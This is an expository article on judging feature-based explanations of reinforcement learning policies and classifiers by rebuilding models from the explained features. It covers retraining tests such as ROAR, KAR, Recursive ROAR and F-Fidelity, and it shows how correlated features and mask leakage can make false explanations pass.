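# Testing an Explanation by Rebuilding the Policy from Its Explained Features

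## What the test compares

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software to make a series of decisions. The software, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and then observes again. Training produces a policy: a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. The total reward that a policy collects in one run of the task, an episode, is its return. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write the expected return of a policy π as

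J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

where s_t is the state of the environment at step t, a_t is the action, R is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Evaluations often leave the discount out and average the plain sum over many episodes.

The field of explainable reinforcement learning developed because nobody can read a decision directly off the weights of a large network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. A common kind of explanation lists the features that a policy is said to act on. Features are the separate quantities that make up a state, such as a speed, a patch of pixels or a sensor reading. Such a list can be wrong, and one check is to build or run a policy that has only the listed features and see how much of the original policy's performance or behaviour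 it retains.

A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels along corridors and has a camera and a distance sensor. Each gives a reading of "clear" or "blocked" for the way ahead, and the two readings have agreed in every corridor where the robot has trained or worked. At each step the robot drives on or swerves. Training happened to produce a policy that depends on the camera alone, because the network's weights on the distance sensor are zero. An engineer who does not know this runs an explanation method, which wrongly identifies the distance sensor as the feature the policy depends on. Whether rebuilding the policy would expose the error depends on what the engineer compares.

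### The procedure and its variants

The general procedure has four steps.

1. Take the explanation and write down the features it lists.
2. Fix that list before looking at any results. These are the explained features.
3. Train, distil or run a policy that has access to the explained features only. This is the rebuilt policy.
4. Compare the rebuilt policy with the original, in the same environment or on the same recorded states.

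In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took this approach with explanations in ordinary sentences, of the form "I take this action when interference is below medium and signal quality is low". They converted each sentence into a rule. When two actions had the same condition, their best-scoring version chose the action the original policy had taken more often under that condition. They then used the rules instead of the network to choose actions in the environment.

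Other studies differ from this one in a few choices that affect what the result means, including whether to retrain. An evaluator can keep the original network and hide the unexplained features from it, which takes little compute and tests the network in question. But a network needs some value for every input. If the engineer blanks the robot's camera, the policy receives a black image unlike anything in its training, and its next action may depend more on the blackness than on the missing information. Qian and colleagues warn that naive masking of this kind can make feature scores unreliable. The remove-and-retrain approach avoids this problem by training a new model on the reduced inputs, but it tests a different model from the one the explanation is about.

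The rebuilt policy can imitate the original's recorded actions, which is called distillation, or it can learn from the reward without reference to the original. Saulières makes the same distinction between a surrogate that imitates an opaque policy and a policy that is readable from the start; decision trees are the most common surrogates in the survey. The rebuilt policy can also be restricted to certain inputs, such as pixels and sensors, or to certain features inside the network, which may be concepts that people have named or patterns that another network has found.

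### Measuring the difference

The simplest measurement is the performance gap:

performance gap = J(original) − J(rebuilt)

Suppose the original policy has a return of 100, the rebuilt policy 92, and a policy that picks actions at random 20. The gap is 8. Whether 8 is small depends on how much a policy can earn without any information, so it helps to compute the share of performance that the rebuilt policy recovers:

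recovered share = (J(rebuilt) − J(random)) / (J(original) − J(random))

The recovered share here is 72/80, or 90%. If the random policy had earned 84, the recovered share would have been only 50% with the same gap of 8.

The recovered share can exceed 100%. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a network into decision trees on a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. Trees seven or more levels deep matched the network's return or slightly beat it. A tree that really does earn more must act differently somewhere, and Dahlin and colleagues accordingly argue that performance alone does not show how well a distilled controller matches its original. They also measure action agreement, which many papers call fidelity:

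action agreement = (number of states in S where both policies choose the same action) / (number of states in S)

Researchers agree on the formula but not on which states S should include. S is usually the set of states that the original policy visited, and it has that meaning here unless another is given. Dahlin and colleagues instead used a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities covering the car's possible states, which gives states the car seldom reaches the same weight as states it passes through in every episode. Where a grid is impractical, they use a validation set of states.

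Averaging over visited states has its own weakness, because most of those states may be easy. Suppose the robot's log holds 1,000 states and the corridor is clear in 950 of them. A rebuilt policy that has no sensors and always drives on would agree with the original in 95% of the states, but it would hit the first obstacle in its path.

Rules can match most of a policy's actions and still perform poorly. Terra and colleagues tested rules in CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their rules matched about 73% of the original policy's recorded actions, averaged over the set-ups they tried, but earned about 17% of the highest return in that environment. A likely reason is that a few wrong pushes tilt the pole into positions that the original policy never let it reach, so the recorded actions don't cover them. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) gives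 some support for this explanation. It compared imitators in simulated mazes and found that those trained on states they reached themselves needed about a third as many steps to recover the teacher's full return as those trained on the teacher's states. Training on the teacher's states gave better results only when the imitators were compared on the teacher's trajectories. Action agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose states it was averaged over, and it helps to report the return alongside it.

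### What a good score can mean

People run this test with at least three different questions in mind:

- Do the explained features hold enough information for the task?
- Do they hold enough information to reproduce this policy's actions?
- Are they the features that this policy uses?

Training from reward and measuring the recovered share helps show whether the explained features contain enough information for the task, while distillation and action agreement help show whether they contain enough to reproduce the policy's actions. A good score on either doesn't necessarily show what the policy uses, as the robot example illustrates.

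The engineer trains a new policy on the distance sensor alone. Because the sensor has always agreed with the camera, the new policy earns the full return, and the recovered share is 100%. The new policy also chooses the same action as the original in every recorded state, so action agreement is 100%. The distance sensor therefore holds enough information to do the task and reproduce the policy. But the original policy does not use the sensor, so the explanation passes the test even though it is false.

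Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because a policy that depends on the camera and one that depends on the distance sensor leave identical records as long as the sensors agree. We can distinguish the policies only in a situation where the two readings differ. At a glass door, for example, the camera reads "clear", the distance sensor reads "blocked", and the original policy drives into the glass.

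Features in real data often correlate, so a model can use one in place of another. In the video game Pong, for example, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a policy could base its moves on the position of either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers groups of features that correlate with one another and are otherwise alike. For every feature in such a group, some trained model relies on that feature first. Which feature a particular model relies on first therefore depends on chance in sampling and tie-breaking during training, much as the robot's network came to rely on the camera by chance.

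Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give a medical example similar to the robot's unused sensor. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. They then scored the features with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. One version of the method gave credit to body mass index, which the model had never received, because it correlates with features the model did receive. Chen and colleagues consider this a defect in some settings but not others. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response may want credit spread over all the informative candidates, but the same scores would mislead a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what the bank's model depends on.

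Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give a reason to think that the features a policy uses can matter in practice even when two policies behave identically. They trained 100 networks on the same expert decisions in a simulated taxi task, changing only the random seed. Using a model checker, which works out every reachable state exactly instead of sampling episodes, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed the required five jobs. Rankings of feature importance still differed among those 82. They then took five of the 82 and lengthened the task. At seven jobs, one still always succeeded, one succeeded with probability 0.94, one with probability 0.18, and two never did.

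This is good evidence that identical behaviour can come from different policies, but weaker evidence about which features those policies use. The rankings come from an attribution method that could be wrong, and in the paper's examples they differ mainly in the order below first place. The longer task also presumably involves job counts outside the networks' training data, where the networks could diverge for reasons unrelated to the rankings.

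### Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

The explained features are sufficient if the performance or actions in question can be recovered from them alone, and necessary if performance or behaviour is lost without them. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both terms precisely for a fixed model f and a single input x. Let f_S(x) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their values and random draws from a reference distribution replace the rest. The set S is sufficient if f_S(x) is within a small tolerance ε of f(x). It is necessary if randomising S while keeping the other features brings the average output within ε of its value when every feature is randomised. A set can be sufficient without being necessary, since the remaining features may also carry the relevant information.

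For the robot, the answers depend on whether the engineer retrains:

| | Camera only | Distance sensor only |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, other input blanked | works | fails |
| New policy trained on that input | works | works |

Either sensor is enough for the task, so the task requires neither one in particular. The original policy does need the camera, so blanking it exposes the false explanation that retraining failed to detect. However, removing one input at a time can also miss features that a policy uses. For example, a different policy might swerve when either sensor reads "blocked". When both do, forcing one to read "clear" changes nothing because the other still triggers the swerve, so neither sensor is necessary even though the policy uses both.

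In reinforcement learning, evaluators usually run the test in both directions, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and expect performance to drop, or remove the others and expect little change.

The word "sufficient" first had a different meaning in this literature. In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions, the expected return of an action is a sum of terms, each the expected number of visits to some situation multiplied by its reward. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) look for the fewest terms that prove the recommended action best, even if every omitted term takes its worst possible value. These terms justify the action, but nobody could rebuild the policy from them. For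 a system that advises students on courses, one term was enough in 134 cases and two in the other 48.

The scores closer to the present test come from work on text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight the passage supporting an answer, define two of them. Write m(x) for the model's probability for its answer given the full text x, and r for the highlighted passage:

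sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

A low sufficiency score is better because it means the passage alone preserves the answer. A high comprehensiveness score means that deleting the passage hurts the model's prediction, so this score measures how necessary the passage is. Both scores use the existing model without retraining it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the original policy uses to decide. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. "Distance sensor" is a very plausible account of how a robot avoids obstacles, probably more plausible than the true one. In the *ERASER* results on movie reviews, the more plausible explanations scored lower on a measure of faithfulness. Words picked out by attention,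 a set of weights inside the network, matched the passages that human annotators had marked better than words from LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text, scored higher on comprehensiveness, the faithfulness measure (0.187 against 0.129). Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality.

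They also point out that inferring faithfulness from matching behaviour requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The robot is a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for degrees of faithfulness, perhaps for particular tasks or regions of the input space, rather than a strict pass or fail, because an explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong on some inputs.

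*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a graded measure of how much a language model's explanation of its own answer helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. The measure divides the observer's gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible, much as the recovered share does with return, and it ranges from 11% to 37% across 18 models. The related questions come from real datasets, which keeps them realistic. But if two features always agree in the data, they will also agree in the test questions, so an explanation that lists the wrong one would score just as well.

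## Removing or keeping input features and retraining

The least computationally demanding way to test a list of explained features is to blank some inputs and run the trained network unchanged. Researchers developed this test, and the retraining tests that grew out of it, mainly on classifiers, which assign a label to an image or a text, so most results are measured in accuracy rather than return. The explanations come from attribution methods, which score each input feature by its importance to a model's decision. For an image, the features are pixels, and an evaluator replaces the highest-scoring ones with a neutral grey and runs the network again. A steep fall in accuracy suggests that the attribution method found pixels the network needed.

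But accuracy can also fall because a picture full of grey holes, like the robot's blanked camera, is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and ResNet-50, a standard image network that labels 76.68% of the clean test images correctly. When they blanked 90% of the pixels in each image at random, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

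The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, but the original network could not use it in that form. About 63 of the 76 points of accuracy it lost were due to the images' unfamiliar appearance. Since blanking random pixels does this much damage, a steep fall in accuracy is poor evidence that an explanation is right.

### Remove and retrain (ROAR)

Hooker and colleagues' solution, which they call ROAR (remove and retrain), is to let a new network get used to the blanks:

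1. Train a network and use an attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-scoring fraction of pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the modified training images. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
4. Repeat the training several times, because each run gives a slightly different network, and repeat the whole procedure for different fractions.
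5. Do the same with a random ranking of the pixels and compare.

The quantity of interest is the margin over the random ranking:

margin = accuracy after random removal − accuracy after removal by the explanation

A good explanation has a large positive margin, because removing the pixels it ranks highest hurts more than removing the same number at random.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods and variants on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). For each method and dataset, they removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels, and they also made versions that kept those fractions instead. They trained five networks on each of the resulting 540 modified datasets, or 2,700 networks in total. As a second control, they ranked pixels with a Sobel filter, which detects edges without using any information about the network.

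*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, considers ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for the change in the inputs, but notes that the computation required has mostly limited it to small experiments. Tables of named quantities require less computation, and they resemble a policy's sensor readings more closely than pixels do. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies ROAR to records of income and credit-card default; the credit-card records have only 23 features. It averages the feature scores over all the training records to get a single ranking, replaces the top features with their training means and retrains the model. Because every record loses the same features, the pattern of removed features can't reveal the answer for a particular record, as it can when each image has its own mask.

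### An example with a known answer

To check that retraining helps, Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which they knew which features carried the label. Each example has 16 features, collected in a vector x, and a label y:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

y = 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0

The number z determines the label, η is a disturbance that all the features share, and ε is noise. All three are drawn again from a standard normal distribution for each example, while the vectors a and d stay fixed. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only the first four of the 16 features depend on z.

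They fitted a linear model by least squares and compared the correct ranking of the features with a random ranking and a reversed one, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under the reversed ranking, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) had been removed, then fell as the informative ones were removed.

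The formula helps explain the difference. The disturbance η is typically about ten times as large as the signal from z, so a linear model has to subtract it, and it can use the uninformative features to do this. A smaller example with three features shows the effect:

f₁ = 0.1z + η,  f₂ = −0.1z + η,  f₃ = η

A model that computes f₁ − f₃ gets 0.1z and is always right. If f₃ is blanked, the same model computes 0.1z + η, which has the correct sign only about 53% of the time. A retrained model can instead compute f₁ − f₂ = 0.2z, which always has the correct sign.

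The result can also be read less favourably, because a model that computes f₁ − f₃ does depend on f₃. Hooker and colleagues treat the fall without retraining as a mistake, since the removed features carry no information about the label. But in this example, the test without retraining correctly identifies which features the original model uses, while retraining identifies which features the task requires.

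### Which attribution methods beat a random ranking

Three of the methods Hooker and colleagues tested were widely used. The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. All three did about as well as the random ranking or worse. For example, with 90% of ImageNet pixels removed, accuracy was 68.20% under Integrated Gradients and 63.53% under random removal, a margin of about −5 points. Overall, none of the three did better than the edge filter either.

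Averaging the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image (SmoothGrad) didn't help, but squaring the scores before averaging them (SmoothGrad-Squared) or taking their variance (VarGrad) did. Removing 90% of the pixels according to VarGrad scores computed from plain gradients lowered ImageNet accuracy to 10.41%, a margin of 53 points.

Later comparisons agree in part with these results, which were published at a conference in 2019. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. When Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop or DeepSHAP (an approximation to Shapley values) ranked the pixels, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them had been removed. Four other methods did find important pixels. One was Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the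 network's last convolutional layer. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an improved version of Integrated Gradients that brought CIFAR-10 accuracy down to about 30% with half the pixels removed, the steepest fall among the methods it compared.

Part of the original failure seems to come from how the pixels were sorted. A negative attribution score means that a pixel counts against the label. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that sorting from the highest score down leaves strongly negative pixels until last, even though the network may depend heavily on them. In one handwritten 7, the negative pixels formed a 1. A retrained network can learn a good deal from these remaining pixels.

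Hooker and colleagues' supplementary results support this explanation. When they squared the scores of the three basic methods, so that large negative scores ranked as high as large positive ones, all three did slightly better than random. But the improvement was much smaller than with SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, so the sign of the scores probably explains only some of the failure.

### Keep and retrain (KAR)

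ROAR tests whether the top-ranked features are necessary. To test whether they are sufficient, the evaluator keeps them, blanks everything else and retrains. Hooker and colleagues call this KAR, for keep and retrain. KAR is the closest of these tests to building a policy from its explained features. If the explanation is good, the model retrained under KAR should have high accuracy.

They found KAR to be "a poor discriminator between estimators". Keeping the top-ranked half of the ImageNet pixels gave an accuracy between 69% and 73% for every ranking they report, including the random one. Removing that half gave accuracies from 39% to 73%.

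The most informative comparison is at the extremes, where both tests leave a tenth of the pixels. KAR leaves the tenth that the explanation ranks highest, and ROAR at 90% removal leaves the tenth that it ranks lowest. Hooker and colleagues' results for ImageNet were:

| Ranking | Accuracy with the highest-ranked 10% (KAR) | Accuracy with the lowest-ranked 10% (ROAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60% | 63.53% |
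| Sobel edge filter | 65.79% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 67.63% | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38% | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 71.03% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (on gradients) | 63.25% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad (on gradients) | 53.38% | 10.41% |

Much of KAR's weakness comes from the high accuracy in the random row. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a random tenth of them gives a coarse copy of the picture, which is enough for a retrained network to do most of the task. Even a perfect explanation could presumably improve on this by only about 13 points, because the network reaches just 76.68% with every pixel. ROAR leaves far more room to improve on random selection, since accuracy can fall from 63.53% almost to zero.

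The recovered share, with random guessing as its baseline, can therefore make an explanation look better than it is. A guess among 1,000 categories is right 0.1% of the time. Against that baseline, the top tenth of the pixels according to Integrated Gradients recovers 92% of the network's performance, which sounds impressive until one sees that a random tenth recovers 83%. A stricter baseline is a model trained on a random selection of the same size:

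adjusted share = (J(rebuilt) − J(random features)) / (J(original) − J(random features))

The share for Integrated Gradients falls to 52% when accuracy replaces J. The same correction would make sense for a policy with many overlapping sensors.

The methods also rank differently under KAR than under ROAR. VarGrad did best under ROAR but worst under KAR, ten points below random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tend to select whole objects, while the other methods select pixels scattered across the image. A tenth of the pixels in one clump may give a network less information than a tenth spread over the scene, so the arrangement of the selected pixels probably matters as well as their content. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes this disagreement between the two orders of removal as a general weakness of ROAR, which a later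 variant, ROAD, tries to reduce by filling in the missing pixels differently.

On Birdsnap, Hooker and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients and retrained the network on only the top tenth of the pixels. It reached 65.36% accuracy, close to the 66.65% it achieves on whole images. Keeping only the bottom tenth gave 64.54%, while a random tenth gave about 37%. Someone who ran only KAR would conclude that the explanation had identified almost everything the task needs, but the lowest-ranked pixels do nearly as well. One possible reason is that the bottom of the ranking contains pixels with strongly negative attributions. Another is that the choice of pixels itself reveals information about the label.

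Cai and colleagues dispute the verdict on KAR. They argue that Hooker and colleagues exaggerated ROAR's advantage by comparing methods with signed scores, which ROAR handles badly, against methods whose scores are all positive. They tested three methods with signed scores on three small image datasets, keeping 10% of the pixels. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, KAR gave 60.4% for the plain gradient, 62.7% for SmoothGrad and 72.0% for Integrated Gradients, against 60.2% for random pixels. Integrated Gradients also came first on the other two datasets, though on CIFAR-10 its lead over SmoothGrad was under half a point, well within the variation between runs.

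So KAR can separate some explanations, but it is harder to say whether it separates them correctly. Cai and colleagues expected, on theoretical grounds, that Integrated Gradients would win, and they count KAR's agreement as evidence for KAR. But the test is partly supposed to settle whether that theory leads to better explanations in practice. Their CIFAR-10 results also repeat the pattern from Birdsnap. SmoothGrad's top tenth gave 83.5%, its bottom tenth 84.2% and a random tenth 63.3%. It therefore seems wise to run KAR together with ROAR and to trust a high KAR score only if the features left out do clearly worse.

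### Redundant features and Recursive ROAR

ROAR can also fail when input features are redundant. If the engineer removes the delivery robot's camera and retrains, the new policy can use the distance sensor instead and still earn the full return. ROAR then gives no credit to the explanation that the original policy depends on the camera, even though that explanation is true.

Hooker and colleagues recognise that when accuracy does not fall, either the removed features were unimportant or other features carry the same information. They recommend testing many fractions and looking for a sudden drop, which would occur when the last of a group of redundant features is removed. They also advise evaluators to blank any inputs that the model is known to ignore before retraining, so that the new model cannot start using them. If the robot's distance sensor were blanked first, removing the camera would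 lower the retrained policy's performance. But the engineer would already have to know that the original policy ignores the distance sensor, which is much of what she wants to find out.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) offer a more general remedy in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They work with text, where the features are tokens (words or pieces of words) and a special mask token takes the place of grey pixels. One of their examples is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an explanation correctly picks out "great" and the evaluator masks it, "liked" still shows that the review is positive.

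Their method, Recursive ROAR, computes the importance scores again after each round:

1. Score the tokens and mask the top 10% in each text.
2. Train a new model on the masked texts.
3. Score the remaining tokens using the new model, and mask the next 10% while leaving the earlier masks in place.
4. Continue until everything is masked, and compare the accuracy at each stage with random masking.

After "great" is removed, the new model has to use "liked", so a faithful attribution method should identify "liked" next. Madsen and colleagues tested this on the artificial data with 16 features, using a linear model's weights as the explanation. Ordinary ROAR did worse than the correct order of removal because the first model's weights did not rank all the redundant features highly. Recursive ROAR matched the correct order exactly.

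They then tested attribution methods on eight text datasets with two kinds of network: an LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence, and RoBERTa, a transformer already trained on a large amount of text. They summarise each result as a ratio of two areas on a graph of performance against the share of tokens masked:

score = (area between the random curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked)

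A score of 100% means that performance fell to its lowest level at once, and a score of zero or below means that the explanation did no better than random. The LSTM has attention weights, which can themselves serve as an explanation. Some of the scores were:

| Task | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
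| Detecting diabetes from health records | 66.5% | 57.4% | 11.4% | 57.9% | 26.1% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 36.5% | 18.7% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| Questions that need three facts (bAbI-3) | 77.7% | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | −27.9% |

No method was best on every task and network. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients scored worse than random with the LSTM but had the best score of any method with RoBERTa. It also takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is rarely worthwhile. Good results on one task or network are therefore weak evidence that an attribution method will describe another correctly, and an engineer with a new policy would need to run the test again.

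The diabetes task shows how much redundancy can matter. Its records average more than 2,200 tokens and contain a lot of repetition. The gradient did no better than random masking under ordinary ROAR, but clearly beat it under Recursive ROAR. Even the recursive version may miss some redundancy, because it removes tokens in blocks. When Madsen and colleagues used Integrated Gradients on RoBERTa to choose tokens and removed them one at a time, performance on this task fell to 55% after ten tokens. Removing about 51 tokens in a single block lowered it only to 65%.

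Recursive ROAR still cannot show whether the robot's policyused the camera or the distance sensor. Suppose the robot also has a battery-level input, which has no bearing on obstacles. An attribution method that correctly names the camera first will name the distance sensor after retraining, while one that wrongly names the distance sensor first will name the camera next. In both cases, performance collapses after two removals. A method does worse only if it names the battery level before both sensors have been removed. Recursive ROAR can therefore penalise an explanation for naming irrelevant features, but it may not penalise one for naming a feature that the policy could have used but didn't.

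### Avoiding a new model for every explanation

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different model from the one explained. They argue, however, that if removing the selected inputs lowers accuracy more than removing random ones, the selected inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This is plausible when training reliably finds the most useful features. Cai and colleagues reply that this is not guaranteed, because a model may not use features that are relevant to the task. Madsen and colleagues accept this limitation for Recursive ROAR, which they say measures how faithful an explanation is for an architecture on average and cannot evaluate one particular model.

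Retraining also takes a lot of computation, especially for agents that act over time, because their training data depend on their own actions. Several later methods therefore train one model to handle missing features and test every explanation on it.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, mask tokens when they first fine-tune RoBERTa for a task. They leave half of the texts in each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each of the others. The finished model can handle any pattern of masks, so an evaluator can remove or keep the tokens an explanation lists without further training. Accuracy on intact text did not suffer across 16 datasets, but training took roughly twice as long, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn two of the synthetic tasks.

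They also checked that masked texts had become familiar inputs for the specially trained models. When every token is masked, a model can do little better than guess the most common label. The specially trained models did about as well as that, but ordinary models did worse, a clear sign that the masks themselves were distorting their predictions. A statistical test on the models' internal activations gave broadly the same result for texts masked according to each explanation.

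Training with masks from the start removes the gap between the policy that was explained and the policy being tested. An engineer who already has an ordinary finished policy would have to train it further, and would then be testing a different policy. Training with masks may also change which features a policy depends on. A robot whose camera often goes blank during training may learn to use its distance sensor, so an explanation that names only the camera might be true of the ordinary policy but not of the one trained with masks.

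Attribution methods that mask tokens did best overall, and a search for the masking order that most hurts the model's performance scored highest on several tasks. This search optimises the quantity the test measures, so its high scores are expected and aren't independent evidence that its explanations are better.

Cai and colleagues keep the top-ranked pixels and retrain only the last layer of the original network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this takes about a hundredth of the computation that KAR does. It also leaves most of the original network in place, but some of the old problem with unfamiliar inputs remains. On CIFAR-10, keeping the top tenth of the pixels according to Integrated Gradients gave 83.9% accuracy after full retraining and 31.6% when only the last layer was retrained. The frozen layers evidently handle blanked images poorly, so some of that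 loss has nothing to do with the explanation.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, limit how much they remove. They make a copy of the original model and train it a little further on inputs with up to a fraction β of their features blanked at random. The blanks do not depend on any explanation, so one copy serves for all of them. To test an explanation that marks s of the n input features as important, they remove a random selection of the marked features:

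number removed = the smaller of α·s and β·n

where α is the share of the marked features that the evaluator would like to remove. If an image has 1,000 pixels, the explanation marks 300 of them, α is 1 and β is 10%, the test removes 100 of the 300, chosen at random. It repeats this and averages the results. A second score removes unmarked features under the same limit.

Zheng and colleagues checked whether the scores can be trusted by replacing more and more of an explanation with noise. They assumed that each version was worse than the last, so a good test should recover that order. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, they used explanations from Grad-CAM and removed the important pixels. A correlation of −1 would mean the correct order and +1 the reverse. ROAR scored +0.99, so it rated the noisiest explanations best. Plain masking scored +0.81. F-Fidelity did far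 better, at −0.60, but did not recover the order perfectly.

All the tests recovered the correct order when the important pixels were kept and the others removed. With retraining, this procedure is KAR, so KAR can at least detect noise in an explanation. This does not contradict Hooker and colleagues, who compared different attribution methods with one another. On sensor data from a boiler, however, KAR had a correlation of only 0.36 with the correct order, where 1 is ideal, while F-Fidelity reached 0.86.

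Because F-Fidelity limits how much of the input is removed, it also can't test whether the explained features are enough by themselves. If the limit β is 10%, the model always has at least 90% of its input. Masked fine-tuning makes this test possible because the model has learned to work with any share of its input missing.

Retraining is sometimes unnecessary. On two text datasets, Zheng and colleagues found that masking words without retraining the model ranked the explanations almost perfectly, apparently because those models tolerate missing words well. They suggest first blanking random features and measuring how quickly accuracy falls. If it falls slowly, masking without retraining is adequate, and it has the advantage of testing the original model.

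## Information leaked by the choice of features

Suppose a network labels pictures according to whether an object is on the left or the right. An attribution method correctly gives the object's pixels the highest scores, and an evaluator running ROAR greys them out and retrains. The grey patch shows where the object was, so the new network can still label every picture correctly. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) use this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* to introduce mask leakage, in which the choice of features carries information about the right answer that the features' values do not.

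Mask leakage raises the retrained network's accuracy whether the evaluator removes the top-ranked features or keeps them, so it makes an explanation look worse under ROAR and better under KAR. The error under KAR is more serious for anyone rebuilding a policy. For example, an explanation of the delivery robot might list the battery level in states where the robot drives on, and the colour of the floor in states where it swerves. Neither reading has any bearing on obstacles, but a rebuilt policy that receives only the listed reading can reach 100% action agreement by driving on whenever it gets a battery level and swerving whenever it gets a floor colour.

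### Encoding the answer in one pixel

Some explanation methods produce this kind of code without anyone intending it. They train two networks together. A selector looks at the whole input and chooses a few features, and a predictor receives only those features, with a mask value in place of the rest, and predicts the label. Training typically maximises

log-probability of the correct label − λ × (number of features selected)

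where λ is the penalty for each extra feature. INVASE works this way. A similar method, L2X, limits the number of features in advance instead of penalising it.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, to select one of each image's 784 pixels. The predictor reached 96.0% accuracy, against 97.8% for a network that received whole images. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had identified the digit from the whole image, and the predictor had learned which pixel positions went with which digit.

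Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours such codes. Their first lemma covers tasks where the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels. In these tasks, the best solution for a method that penalises extra features selects at most one feature per input. The selector needs only one position for each label, and MNIST has 784 positions for ten digits. If the label is uncertain, different combinations of features can stand for different probabilities, and the predictor can again ignore the features' values.

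### Features that determine which others matter

A second lemma concerns control-flow features, which determine which other features matter. One of Jethani and colleagues' artificial datasets has 11 features. When x₁₁ is negative, the label depends on x₁ and x₂, and otherwise it depends on x₃ to x₆. A correct explanation should therefore always include x₁₁. But if the selector chooses x₁ and x₂ in one case and x₃ to x₆ in the other, the predictor can infer the sign of x₁₁ from which set it receives. Adding x₁₁ would increase the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best solution leaves it out.

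In practice, L2X selected x₁₁ in 24% of cases and INVASE selected it in 41%. The lemma implies that INVASE should never select it, and Jethani and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to incomplete training. They expect the same problem in medical records. For patients with chest pain, the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. An explanation that names only the scan or the X-ray leaves out the role of troponin.

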